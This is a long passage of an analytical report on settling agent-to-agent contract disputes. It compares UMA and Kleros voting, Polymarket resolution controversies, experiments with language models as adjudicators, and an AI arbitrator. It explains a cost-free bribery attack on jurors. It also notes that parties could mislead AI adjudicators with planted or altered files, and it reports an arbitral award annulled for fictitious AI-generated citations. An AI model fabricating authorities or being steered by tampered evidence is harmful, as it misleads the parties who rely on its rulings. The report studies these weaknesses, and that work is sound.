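If the winner received the loser's whole bond, a dishonest seller could cheat without risk. When it saw a challenge coming, it could challenge its own claim first from a second account, lose the dispute to itself and recover all its money. The buyer could not then earn the reward, because each claim allows only one challenge. UMA therefore keeps half the loser's bond, so the trick costs the seller $30.

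Whoever makes the claim can choose the terms for challenging it. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security company that audited the newer version, warned that a claimant could set an extremely short challenge period, require a bond that nobody else could afford, or replace the token vote with a biased substitute. The escrow contract should therefore fix these terms in advance and ignore any claim that departs from them. A two-hour window gives a buyer's agent that is always running enough time to respond, but a human manager could sleep through it.

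UMA now restricts who can propose answers for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. By default, only accounts with at least five proposals and an accuracy above 95% over the past six months are eligible. Risk Labs, the organisation that develops the protocol, manages the list of eligible accounts and can extend the challenge period for proposals that its software flags.

### When is a challenge worth the money?

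Consider first an outsider who has no interest in the $600. Let *B* be the bond and *q* the probability that the vote will go the challenger's way. The outsider gains *B*/2 with probability *q* and loses *B* otherwise, so a challenge pays on average if:

*q* × *B*/2 − (1 − *q*) × *B* > 0

Dividing by *B* gives *q*/2 > 1 − *q*, so *q* must be greater than 2/3, whatever the size of the bond. An outsider who is 60% sure that the seller is lying should not dispute the claim.

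The buyer has more to gain, because a successful challenge also brings back the price, *R*. Its condition is:

*q* × (*R* + *B*/2) − (1 − *q*) × *B* > 0

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q* × (*R* + 3*B*/2) > *B*, so:

*q* > *B* / (*R* + 3*B*/2)

With *R* = $600 and *B* = $60, the threshold is 60/690, or about 9%. The buyer stands to win $630 and lose $60, so even a weak case is worth trying. If the challenge also costs $30 in fees and staff time, win or lose, the threshold rises to 90/690, or 13%.

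A larger bond discourages weak challenges and makes it riskier for the seller to lie. In the table, a lying seller is assumed to keep the $600 if its claim survives, and otherwise to pay the refund and lose its bond. The table leaves out any reward the seller might get for beating a challenger.

| Bond | The buyer should challenge if its chance of winning is above | Lying stops paying if the chance of exposure is above |
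|---|---|---|
| $60 | 8.7% | 90.9% |
| $500 | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| $1,800 | 54.5% | 25.0% |
| $10,000 | 64.1% | 5.7% |

So a $60 bond hardly deters a lying seller unless the buyer is almost certain to catch it. A $10,000 bond deters the seller, but a small company may be unable to put up that much over a $600 refund, even if it has good evidence. No bond size solves both problems. Also, *q* is the buyer's chance of winning the vote, which may be much lower than its chance of being right.

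A $60 bond would be below UMA's minimum anyway. UMA's *Approved Collateral Types* lists the fee for a vote as 250 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. In the older version, the minimum bond equals that fee, and a winning challenger gets half of whatever the bond exceeds the fee by. A challenger who wins at the minimum bond therefore gains nothing, so outsiders have no reason to challenge. In the newer version, the minimum depends on the share of the bond that UMA keeps, as OpenZeppelin explains. If UMA keeps half and that half has to cover the $250 fee, the minimum is $500, which is a lot to risk in a $600 dispute.

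### Kleros and its juries

Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on blockchains, draws a small jury for each case instead of asking every token holder. Would-be jurors stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that specialises in some type of dispute. The more they stake, the more likely they are to be selected. The jurors read the evidence and choose between the possible rulings, usually two.

Jurors who voted for the final ruling get their stake back, plus a fee and a share of what the other jurors lost. In one court, jurors who voted the other way lose the stake they locked for that vote, which is 5,000 PNK on the Ethereum blockchain, according to Kleros. This is much harsher than UMA's 0.1% penalty. A case in that court takes about 15 days on Ethereum if nobody appeals, or about a week on Gnosis, another blockchain.

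The losing side can appeal to a larger jury. Other people can help pay the appeal fees and earn a reward if that side eventually wins. Under Kleros's usual rule, each new jury has twice as many seats as the last, plus one, so juries of 3, 7 and 15 might hear the same case in turn.

Appeals go to larger juries, which makes it harder for someone with many tokens to win by luck. Someone with 20% of the staked tokens has about a 10% chance of getting a majority on a three-seat jury, 3.3% on a seven-seat jury and 0.4% on a 15-seat jury. According to Kleros, an attacker generally needs more than half of the staked tokens to keep winning as the juries grow.

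Appeals also protect jurors who disagree with a mistaken panel, because the payments depend on the final ruling. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* describes an extreme case, the "lone voice of reason", in which one juror votes against the rest of the panel and a later jury agrees with that juror. The dissenter then receives all the fees and lost deposits from the first round.

But someone has to pay for the larger juries. If each juror costs $10, the first four juries cost $30, $70, $150 and $310, or $560 altogether. Few people would spend that much on a $600 dispute, so the parties in a small case will often have to accept the first jury's decision.

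### Why would voters choose the truth?

Both systems reward voters for agreeing with each other, because neither has a known correct answer to check votes against. They rely on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate may both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. An answer that people choose for this reason is called a *Schelling point*.

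The designers of UMA and Kleros expect the truth to be the Schelling point. If thousands of people saw a team win the final, a voter can be confident that other voters will name that team. Coordinating on a lie is harder because there are many possible lies and, in UMA, votes are secret until everyone has committed. Voters who want only the reward should therefore report what happened.

The argument requires voters to have similar evidence and to know that they do. UMA accepts questions only if there is public evidence that voters can check for themselves. Suppose a juror spends three hours on the two translation logs and discovers that the seller has altered 2,000 entries. If the other jurors spent ten minutes and found the seller's log more professional, the careful juror would expect to lose money by voting for the buyer. The rewards encourage jurors to predict each other's votes, an objection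 that Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises against Kleros. Appeals help if the careful juror can expect a later jury to look more closely, but a $600 dispute may never reach a later jury.

UMA's penalty for disagreeing with the majority is small, so voters lose little by voting their conscience or by accepting a bribe. Someone with 10,000 staked tokens would lose only ten of them.

### A bribe that costs nothing

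Paying bribes to most of the voters is expensive. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a cheaper method, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The briber promises to pay people who vote for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Suppose a juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and loses $20 for voting against it. The seller offers $31 to anyone who votes for its false claim and ends up in the minority. That covers the $20 loss and the missed $10, with $1 left over. A juror who thinks only about money then faces these results:

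| | The majority votes for the truth | The majority votes for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| The juror votes for the truth | Gains $10 | Loses $20 |
| The juror votes for the lie | Loses $20, receives $31: gains $11 | Gains $10 |

A juror who votes for the lie earns $1 more if the others vote honestly and $30 more if they don't. Every juror who reasons like this votes for the lie, so the lie wins and the seller pays nothing. Secret voting doesn't prevent the attack, because the briber can wait until the votes are public before deciding whom to pay.

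Several things could stop the bribe from working. Jurors have to believe that the seller will pay, though it could convince them by locking the money in a smart contract. The seller also needs enough money to pay $31 to every juror who could end up in the minority. In a jury of three, that is only one juror, so $31 is enough. In a jury of 63, it is up to 31 jurors, so the seller would need $961, which is more than the case is worth, although it expects to get this money back. Some jurors will also refuse bribes because they are honest, and if enough of them do, the seller has to pay everyone who accepted.

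UMA's main defence against dishonest voting is the price of its token. Withdrawing a stake takes a week, so voters who approve an obvious lie may see the value of their tokens collapse before they can sell. UMA acknowledges in its documentation that the price would probably not fall to zero. A single $600 dispute between two obscure companies would hardly move it. The defence is more plausible for a large theft that everyone notices, but an attacker would also have reason to pay a larger bribe for a large theft.

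An attacker could instead buy enough tokens to decide the vote. The voting rule counts only staked tokens, although UMA describes this attack as requiring 65% of all its tokens. If honest voters had staked 20 million tokens, an attacker would need to stake about 37 million to reach 65%. Someone with just over 35% of the stake could block any answer they opposed, but could not choose the answer themselves.

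Whether such attacks pay depends on how much money the voters control. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a discussion on a forum for Ethereum researchers, notes that taking over the juries could be profitable if the disputes are worth enough compared with the total value of PNK. This is hard to check because nobody knows how much is at stake across all the contracts that might send a case to Kleros.

### The translation dispute

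If the contract uses the gateway's log to settle disputes, Chainlink nodes could each fetch the gateway's total and report the median of their results. That would protect the buyer and seller against a few dishonest nodes, but not against a dishonest gateway. The nodes could also send test calls to the seller from several cities. This would provide independent measurements of the test calls, but not of the buyer's 100,000 calls.

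A web-data proof could show which terms the seller's website served on the day of the purchase, or what its dashboard displayed. It would be most useful if the seller had later edited the page.

UMA's voters could recount the late calls if the gateway published its log. If they had only the parties' own logs, they could check the addition, but they couldn't tell whether the buyer had changed the arrival times or the seller had left out some calls. A Kleros jury would have the same difficulty, though it could judge evidence that is hard to reduce to a number. For example, it could read 50 of the translations and decide whether they were gibberish.

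None of these systems can determine where the calls should have been timed. The seller's 96.2% and the buyer's 92.8% may both be accurate. If four Chainlink nodes read the seller's log and three read the buyer's, the median is 96.2%. If one node switches to the buyer's log, the median becomes 92.8% and the money goes to the other party, even though nothing about the calls has changed.

Voters could choose whose clock to use, and the smart contract would pay out accordingly. But they would be deciding what "within 200 milliseconds" means, and no record of the calls can show that they chose correctly. Each might expect the others to pick the seller's clock because cloud contracts often use it, or the buyer's because the buyer was the one waiting. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) lists ambiguous wording among the risks of UMA's system. UMA's standard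 format for yes-or-no questions does include a third answer, "cannot be determined", with a default value of 0.5. If the parties had written their smart contract to accept that answer, it could split the money and send each of them $300.

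## How well has voting by token holders settled contested facts?

Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events, is the largest public test of UMA's optimistic oracle. Bettors buy "Yes" or "No" tokens on a question. When Polymarket settles the question, each winning token pays $1 and losing tokens become worthless.

A proposer typically posts a $750 bond, as does a challenger, who usually has two hours to dispute the answer, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*. The first challenge only leads to a new proposal. A second sends the question to UMA's token holders, who vote after a day or two of debate on Discord. A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days in all.

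### Zelensky's suit

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had mostly worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2025, bettors traded more than $200 million on whether he would wear a suit before July. "Yes" would win if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, and the decision was to be based on a consensus of credible reporting.

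On 24 June, Zelensky arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. Nobody questioned the photographs. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Derek Guy, who writes about menswear, thought it met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't see it as one. On 1 July, Polymarket stated that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that Zelensky wore a suit. UMA's voters then chose "No".

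This dispute was over the meaning of "suit", so a clearer photograph would not have settled it. Whoever wrote the contract relied on journalists instead of defining the word, but journalists don't all use it the same way. Polymarket's statement also left the voters little to decide, since its guide tells them to consider such clarifications.

Two platforms can settle the same event differently if their rules are worded differently. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at a show. She appeared on stage but did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance. The rules of its rival Kalshi excluded dancing or appearing without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi froze trading and settled the bets at the last traded price.

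### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a large reserve of bitcoin. The contract "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" drew more than $60 million of trading, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

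Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the first proposed answer, "No", came before people had noticed the filing. The second was also "No", and bettors challenged both. On 3 June, about 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

Both sides could accept that the sale took place in May, but they disagreed about when the evidence had to be public. Some token holders argued on Discord that the announcement had come after the deadline. Galaxy Research, which studies the crypto industry, argued that the filing should have made the answer "Yes" (Le, 2026, *Polymarket Resolves Strategy Bitcoin Sale Dispute*).

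Galaxy Research seems to be right based on the wording of the question, because the deadline applies to the sale, not to its announcement. The best argument for "No" is that bettors need a final result, and evidence can keep turning up for years. But that is a reason to set a deadline for evidence, and this filing was public before the vote. The June contract settled as "Yes", but that doesn't show which reading is correct, because a sale in May is also a sale by the end of June.

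The translation contract could have the same problem. Suppose the month of service ends on 30 June and the gateway's operator publishes its log on 1 July. A voter who followed the Strategy decision could conclude that nobody had shown a shortfall by the deadline, and the seller would then keep the $600 no matter how late its replies were.

### The Iran peace deal

The largest of the three disputes was about whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal. Bettors could choose between contracts with different deadlines. By 15 June 2026 they had traded more than $345 million, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). That figure is larger than the sum at stake, because it counts a token each time it changes hands.

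An agreement qualified only if it stated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signaled a "lasting end to hostilities", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* adds that explicitly temporary agreements did not count. The contract with the 15 June deadline also required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments.

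The two governments had agreed on a memorandum of understanding that included an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but also a commitment to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Bettors on "No" argued that this commitment made it an interim deal, especially since it left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later.

They also argued that nobody had signed it in time. Calcalist dates the signing to 14 June, while the critics it interviewed say 17 June, when President Trump appeared to sign the document in France. The signing date matters less if both governments had already confirmed the deal. Trump wrote on 14 June that it was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised the memorandum.

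By the morning of 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes". That day, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the deal, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The final result was "Yes", and Polymarket settled the 15 June contract accordingly.

The dispute was mainly over meaning, and to a lesser extent over what the governments had done by the deadline. "Yes" seems to me a defensible reading of the rules, but not obvious enough to explain a 99% vote. Both sides later launched further attacks, so the agreement did not prove "permanent", but the contract was about what the two countries agreed to, not whether they would keep their promises.

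None of these disputes was mainly about conflicting evidence of what happened, so they are a poor test of whether token holders can establish facts. They are famous partly because the wording was so contentious, and some of the many less famous disputes may well have been simply about facts.

### Voters with money on the result

UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, but their votes are on a public blockchain, and so are bets on Polymarket's international platform. Journalists have used these records to check whether voters were also betting.

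The Wall Street Journal published the best-known analysis with a report by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) says the newspaper could directly link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The second figure is lower because most account holders have no bet on any given dispute. Both could be underestimates, since a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to them.

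These counts do not show how often interested voters changed a result, because a dispute is listed even if its only interested voter held 0.01% of the tokens. But the motive to try can be strong. Under UMA's rules, a voter with $1 million in staked tokens loses about $1,000 by backing a losing answer. A voter who also has a $50,000 bet on the outcome would accept that loss if their vote could swing the result.

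Nine wallets cast roughly half of all the token votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. This figure comes from Nicole and Pogkas's analysis for Bloomberg, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, as summarised in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. The number of people behind the wallets is unknown, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can hold tokens for many people.

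Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300 on the Iran contract, counted the votes in that dispute. He told Calcalist that the seven largest holders had 50.3% of the voting power, reportedly all voted "Yes", and so effectively decided the outcome. This overstates their power, since an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win. But if his figures are shares of the staked tokens, the five largest holders had 41.7% and could have blocked "Yes".

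Bettors may also try to influence voters. DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors often asked them to vote for the outcomes the bettors had backed. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur said his team did not know of anyone approaching token holders directly.

### The case for the system

Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to an article on Webull. The rest are settled quickly and cheaply, and bettors apparently accept the answer or don't think it is worth disputing. UMA argues that its economic incentives keep the voting secure.

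The share is small partly because Polymarket has so many contracts. UMA ruled on close to 2,000 of them within a year, with roughly $5 billion at stake, according to Market Briefs. If the 0.2% covers the same period, there were about a million contracts in total. Rulings rose from 79 a month to 230 in the six months to April 2026, but the number of contracts may have grown too, so disputes may not have become more common per contract.

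A voter known as Scout told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to resolve, and defended the practice. He has a point, because people with money on a question have usually read its rules more carefully than a stranger would. But a court would let the bettors argue the case and have someone else decide it. UMA could similarly bar wallets with a bet on the result from voting, but a voter could get around this by using a second wallet.

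### Does a large majority show that the answer is right?

A vote of 98.6% or 99% would be strong evidence if the voters had reached their views independently. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time, and the majority of nine is right about 73% of the time. If everyone else copies one voter, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many people vote.

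UMA's voters have reasons to follow each other, because they can read the same debate on Discord and they lose money if they back the losing answer. The 0.1% penalty is trivial for one vote, but a voter on the losing side 100 times a year would lose about 9.5% of their stake. DL News reports that voters go along with the majority they expect, and that one admitted voting against their own belief. Hiding the votes until everyone has committed doesn't prevent this if the debate has already shown which side will win.

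Oxford Law Blogs raises a more basic doubt about the theory behind UMA, which depends on there being an answer that every voter expects the others to choose. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would normally settle to save the cost of a dispute, so the disputes that remain may have no such answer.

This argument is weaker on Polymarket, where a challenge can be worth making even if it is almost certain to fail. For a bettor whose tokens will pay $100,000 if the vote goes their way and nothing otherwise, a challenge with a $750 bond is profitable on average if its chance of success is above about 0.75%. Some near-unanimous votes probably reject challenges of this kind, and the majority is right in those cases, but we can't identify those votes from the size of the majority.

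In 2024, UMA token holders decided that Barron Trump, a son of Donald Trump, had not been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. Even Polymarket called that result "wrong" and promised a solution, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*.

To measure how accurate the voters are, people with no bets and no UMA tokens would need to decide a random sample of disputes from the same evidence, without seeing the result. Voters can't be scored against the official outcome, because their votes determined it. Researchers who test language models on these disputes face the same problem.

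### What has changed

UMA adopted its list of approved proposers for Polymarket's contracts in August 2025, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports. The list should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it does not change who votes. The Strategy and Iran disputes both came after it was adopted. If the list was working as intended, both "No" proposals in the Strategy case came from approved proposers.

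Polymarket introduced a new contract system in November 2026. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) examined the software that connects Polymarket's version 2 contracts to UMA's managed oracle, in which administrators can adjust bonds and challenge periods. Accounts run by UMA open each question, and only an approved account can finalise the answer. The software also keeps a permanent history of clarifications, so nobody can hide when Polymarket changed its guidance.

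Disputed questions still go to the token holders. After the first challenge, however, the software opens a second round on the same question, and Polymarket pays out based on the latest round. The token holders also vote on the first round, but that vote doesn't decide who wins the bets. OpenZeppelin describes this as intentional and in line with the older system. It also notes that the code doesn't limit how long a question can stay unresolved, and that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle it if the normal process fails. Bettors therefore have to trust the companies' staff as well as the voters.

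Some bettors who lost on the Iran contract threatened to sue, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*, and litigation over Polymarket followed in July 2026. Readon's *Strange Judges* points out that Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts settle.

Polymarket also runs a separate exchange for US customers, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises. This exchange is more centralised and offers fewer contracts, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). UMA's token holders do not settle disputes on it.

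Disputes continue on the international platform. In early December 2026, a contract about Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, went to final review after bettors challenged two proposed "Yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. The rules rely on the company Arkham to identify Satoshi's wallets. That avoids an argument about who owns them, but bettors can still disagree about whether a particular transaction counts.

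## Can an AI system judge the facts fairly and accurately?

An AI adjudicator could make it affordable to examine the evidence in very small disputes. According to Kota, a bot that UMA built to answer prediction-market questions costs about half a cent per answer. A wrong answer can still cost someone $600, so the parties need to know how often such a system errs and whether one of them could manipulate it.

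Much of the evidence comes from prediction markets, because they supply many questions with official answers.

### Agreeing with the token holders

Wen and colleagues collected 259 Polymarket questions that bettors had disputed and the platform had since settled. They asked five language models to search the web and settle each question under Polymarket's rules, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers counted its majority answer.

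DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max agreed in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228 and GPT-4o in 203. A version of GPT-4o designed for web search did worst, with 185. Qwen Max was the most consistent, giving the same answer all three times on 96% of the questions.

These figures measure agreement with UMA's token holders, whose own accuracy nobody knows. Suppose the token holders were right in 90% of the cases and every question had two possible answers. DeepSeek, which agreed with them 89.58% of the time, could then have been right in anywhere from 79.6% of the cases, if it repeated all of their mistakes, to 99.6%, if it avoided them all.

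The models may also have found the results, or clues to them, while searching. The only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to ignore anything published after the decision, and a search engine can easily return an article that reports the result. Even a search limited to earlier pages could have turned up the betting odds, which often show which answer people expect to win. Wen and colleagues also do not report how often the result was "No", so it is hard to tell how well always answering "No" would have done.

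In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules and dates. Half of the 1,098 markets had led to a dispute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57%, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules gives little warning. So if two principals ask such a model whether their contract is likely to cause a dispute, a "no" should not reassure them much.

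### 1,189 questions with known answers

Kota used questions from Kalshi, whose staff check the results against sources named in advance. These checks give a better standard of accuracy than a token vote, though the staff can also make mistakes. All 1,189 questions came from markets that closed after the start of May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training.

The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which is named GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, and all three models received the same ones. Each model answered yes or no, explained its reasoning and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1.

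Kota compared several ways of getting one answer out of three models:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

Always answering "No" would have scored 59%. The weighted vote beat the best single model by about 12 questions out of 1,189, which could easily be luck.

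Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The weighted vote got 93% of sports questions right, but only 79% of politics questions and 58% of company questions. Oddly, Wen and colleagues' best models scored higher on disputed questions than Kota's did on ordinary ones. The models and searches differed, but this is another reason to suspect that some of Wen and colleagues' models found the official result.

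Many of Kota's errors came from problems with the evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would rise above a certain level by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "No" because they had no evidence that the index had passed that level.

The models in effect put the burden of proof on "Yes" without being instructed to. This tendency could decide the translation case if some of the calls are missing from the logs. An AI adjudicator that treats a missing record as proof that nothing went wrong will favour the seller, regardless of the contract's terms. The parties should therefore tell the adjudicator who has the burden of proof and let it answer that the evidence is insufficient, which Kota's models could not do because they had to choose yes or no.

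### Why three models are little better than one

A majority vote helps most when voters make different mistakes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

The vote was right only 83% of the time, rather than the expected 91% or so, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

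To measure this overlap, Kota scored each model 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores. A correlation of 0 means one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means the two fail on exactly the same questions. The three correlations ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% of the time overall.

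If their errors had been independent, all three models would have been wrong together on about seven questions, but they were wrong together on 114. One of these was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and all three models identified this. But they wrongly answered "No" because no source stated that the bill had become law.

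Some draft protocols for agent disputes call for a panel of AI adjudicators, which would have the same weakness. Three models from three companies do not give fully independent opinions, because they learned from much of the same text and, in Kota's experiment, read the same ten sources. Having each model search for sources separately might improve accuracy more than adding a fourth model.

### Did debate make the models worse?

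In the debate version, each model first answered alone. It then read the other two models' answers and reasoning, with their names removed, and could change its own answer. Kota argues that the fall to 76% happened because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

The detailed results don't support this explanation very well. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. They went from right to wrong 45 times and from wrong to right 43 times, a net loss of two correct answers. Most of the drop in accuracy must have come before the debate. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% when they agreed in the version without debate. The first round was supposed to work the same way in both versions, but Kota used different prompts, which may explain the gap.

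The experiment gives little reason to think that debate is harmful, but no reason to use it either. Kota contrasts it with earlier work by Du and colleagues, in which debate among three models raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. In arithmetic, a model can check another's argument line by line, but when two models disagree about whether a source is reliable, the one that writes better may win.

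### What could software decide alone?

Even if a panel's votes add little accuracy, its disagreements can show which cases need a person. Kota sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and by whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91. Applied to 1,000 cases, the results would look like this:

| The three models' answers | Cases | Correct | Wrong decisions if no person reviews them |
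|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 474 | 97.87% | 10 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 349 | 75.42% | 86 |
| Split two to one | 177 | 57.82% | 75 |

A service that decided only the first group automatically would settle about 470 cases and get about ten of them wrong. People would handle the other 526. If the service also decided the second group, it would settle 823 cases but get 96 of them wrong.

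Ten errors may be acceptable when little is at stake. If every case were about $600, the ten errors would send $6,000 to the wrong side. If human review cost $50 per case, checking all 474 would cost $23,700. The parties would be better off accepting the errors, as long as they didn't consistently favour one side and a party with strong evidence could appeal.

A real service would probably do worse than this. Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions that were then used to score the rule, and 486 of the markets supplied two questions each, so the sample contains fewer separate events than questions.

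More importantly, these were ordinary questions, most of which nobody would have contested. People bring disputes when the evidence conflicts or the wording is unclear, so a larger share of real cases would fall into the lower rows of the table. Some confident answers would also be wrong because a party had misled the models, which nobody tried to do in Kota's experiment.

### Running a check instead of weighing arguments

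Newer models are more capable than the ones in both experiments, and they would probably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence. But better models can still agree on a wrong answer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, consulting and law ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, such as a revenue figure, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

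VeriHarness therefore doesn't count votes. It gives the same model access to the source files, tools for running calculations and written advice on common mistakes. The model then works in three separate sessions:

1. A *resolver* looks for points on which the attempts differ and runs a check that could tell the answers apart. In the researchers' example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and one gives 120 million. The resolver finds that the first two used a draft report and that the final report gives 120 million.
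2. A *challenger* tests the points on which all the attempts agree. In the example, all three attempts give the figure in dollars, but the source is in euros.
3. In the last session, the model reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. If the evidence doesn't settle a point, the model marks it as unresolved.

A majority vote would have answered "100 million dollars" and been wrong about both the number and the currency.

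Across five sets of office tasks, this procedure raised the average score over a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave the model the same files and tools without the instructions, choosing among the attempts produced only about half as much improvement.

In the translation case, a resolver would match the two logs call by call, which could show that the dispute is about the clock. A challenger would examine what both agents assumed, such as whether the 100,000 calls included retries. Neither step depends on which agent writes more persuasively.

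However, the tests of VeriHarness involved one model's attempts at the same task, and nobody had planted false files. Checking a claim against a source file is reliable only if the file is accurate, so a resolver that recomputed the percentage from an altered log would confirm the wrong answer.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles only construction disputes between two parties who submit documents but call no witnesses, so the translation dispute would not qualify. Both sides have to agree to use it.

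The name exaggerates what the software does, because a person makes the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the party corrects the summary.
2. The AI prepares an overview of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. Both parties can comment on it.
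3. The AI analyses each issue and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's decision. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft and can change both.
4. The human arbitrator issues the award.

Letting the parties correct the AI's summaries is a sensible safeguard, because each side knows its own evidence and will notice if the AI has misread an invoice. But the parties don't see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the human arbitrator can catch a mistake there before the decision is final.

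The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% sooner, but it has not published figures on accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the AAA's forecast in February 2026 that the tool could cut the length of a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. The projected savings also call for some caution, because the AI arbitrator had still not produced its first award in March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes the delay partly to the need for both sides to agree. Some of the cost savings presumably come from using less of the human arbitrator's time, which leaves less time to find the AI's errors.

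A fair test would be to give the AI the documents from cases that human arbitrators have already decided, then ask other arbitrators to assess both decisions without knowing which one the AI wrote. It would also be useful to know how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft, though a rate near zero could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that the review is superficial.

In *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has also begun to consider disputes between agents, using a framework of four questions: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed to, and what authority the agent had. These overlap with the questions about identity, authority and meaning in the translation case. None covers what happened after the deal, such as how many calls were late.

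### Would a court enforce the award?

Courts usually enforce an arbitrator's award even if they think it is wrong, so a losing party has a better chance of overturning it by arguing that the arbitrator did not really decide the case. This argument succeeded in the Quebec Superior Court in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

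A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a contractual deadline. The provider and its association pointed out that the award cited court decisions that did not exist. Where the reference numbers were real, they belonged to unrelated cases, and all the authorities that the arbitrator himself relied on were fictitious.

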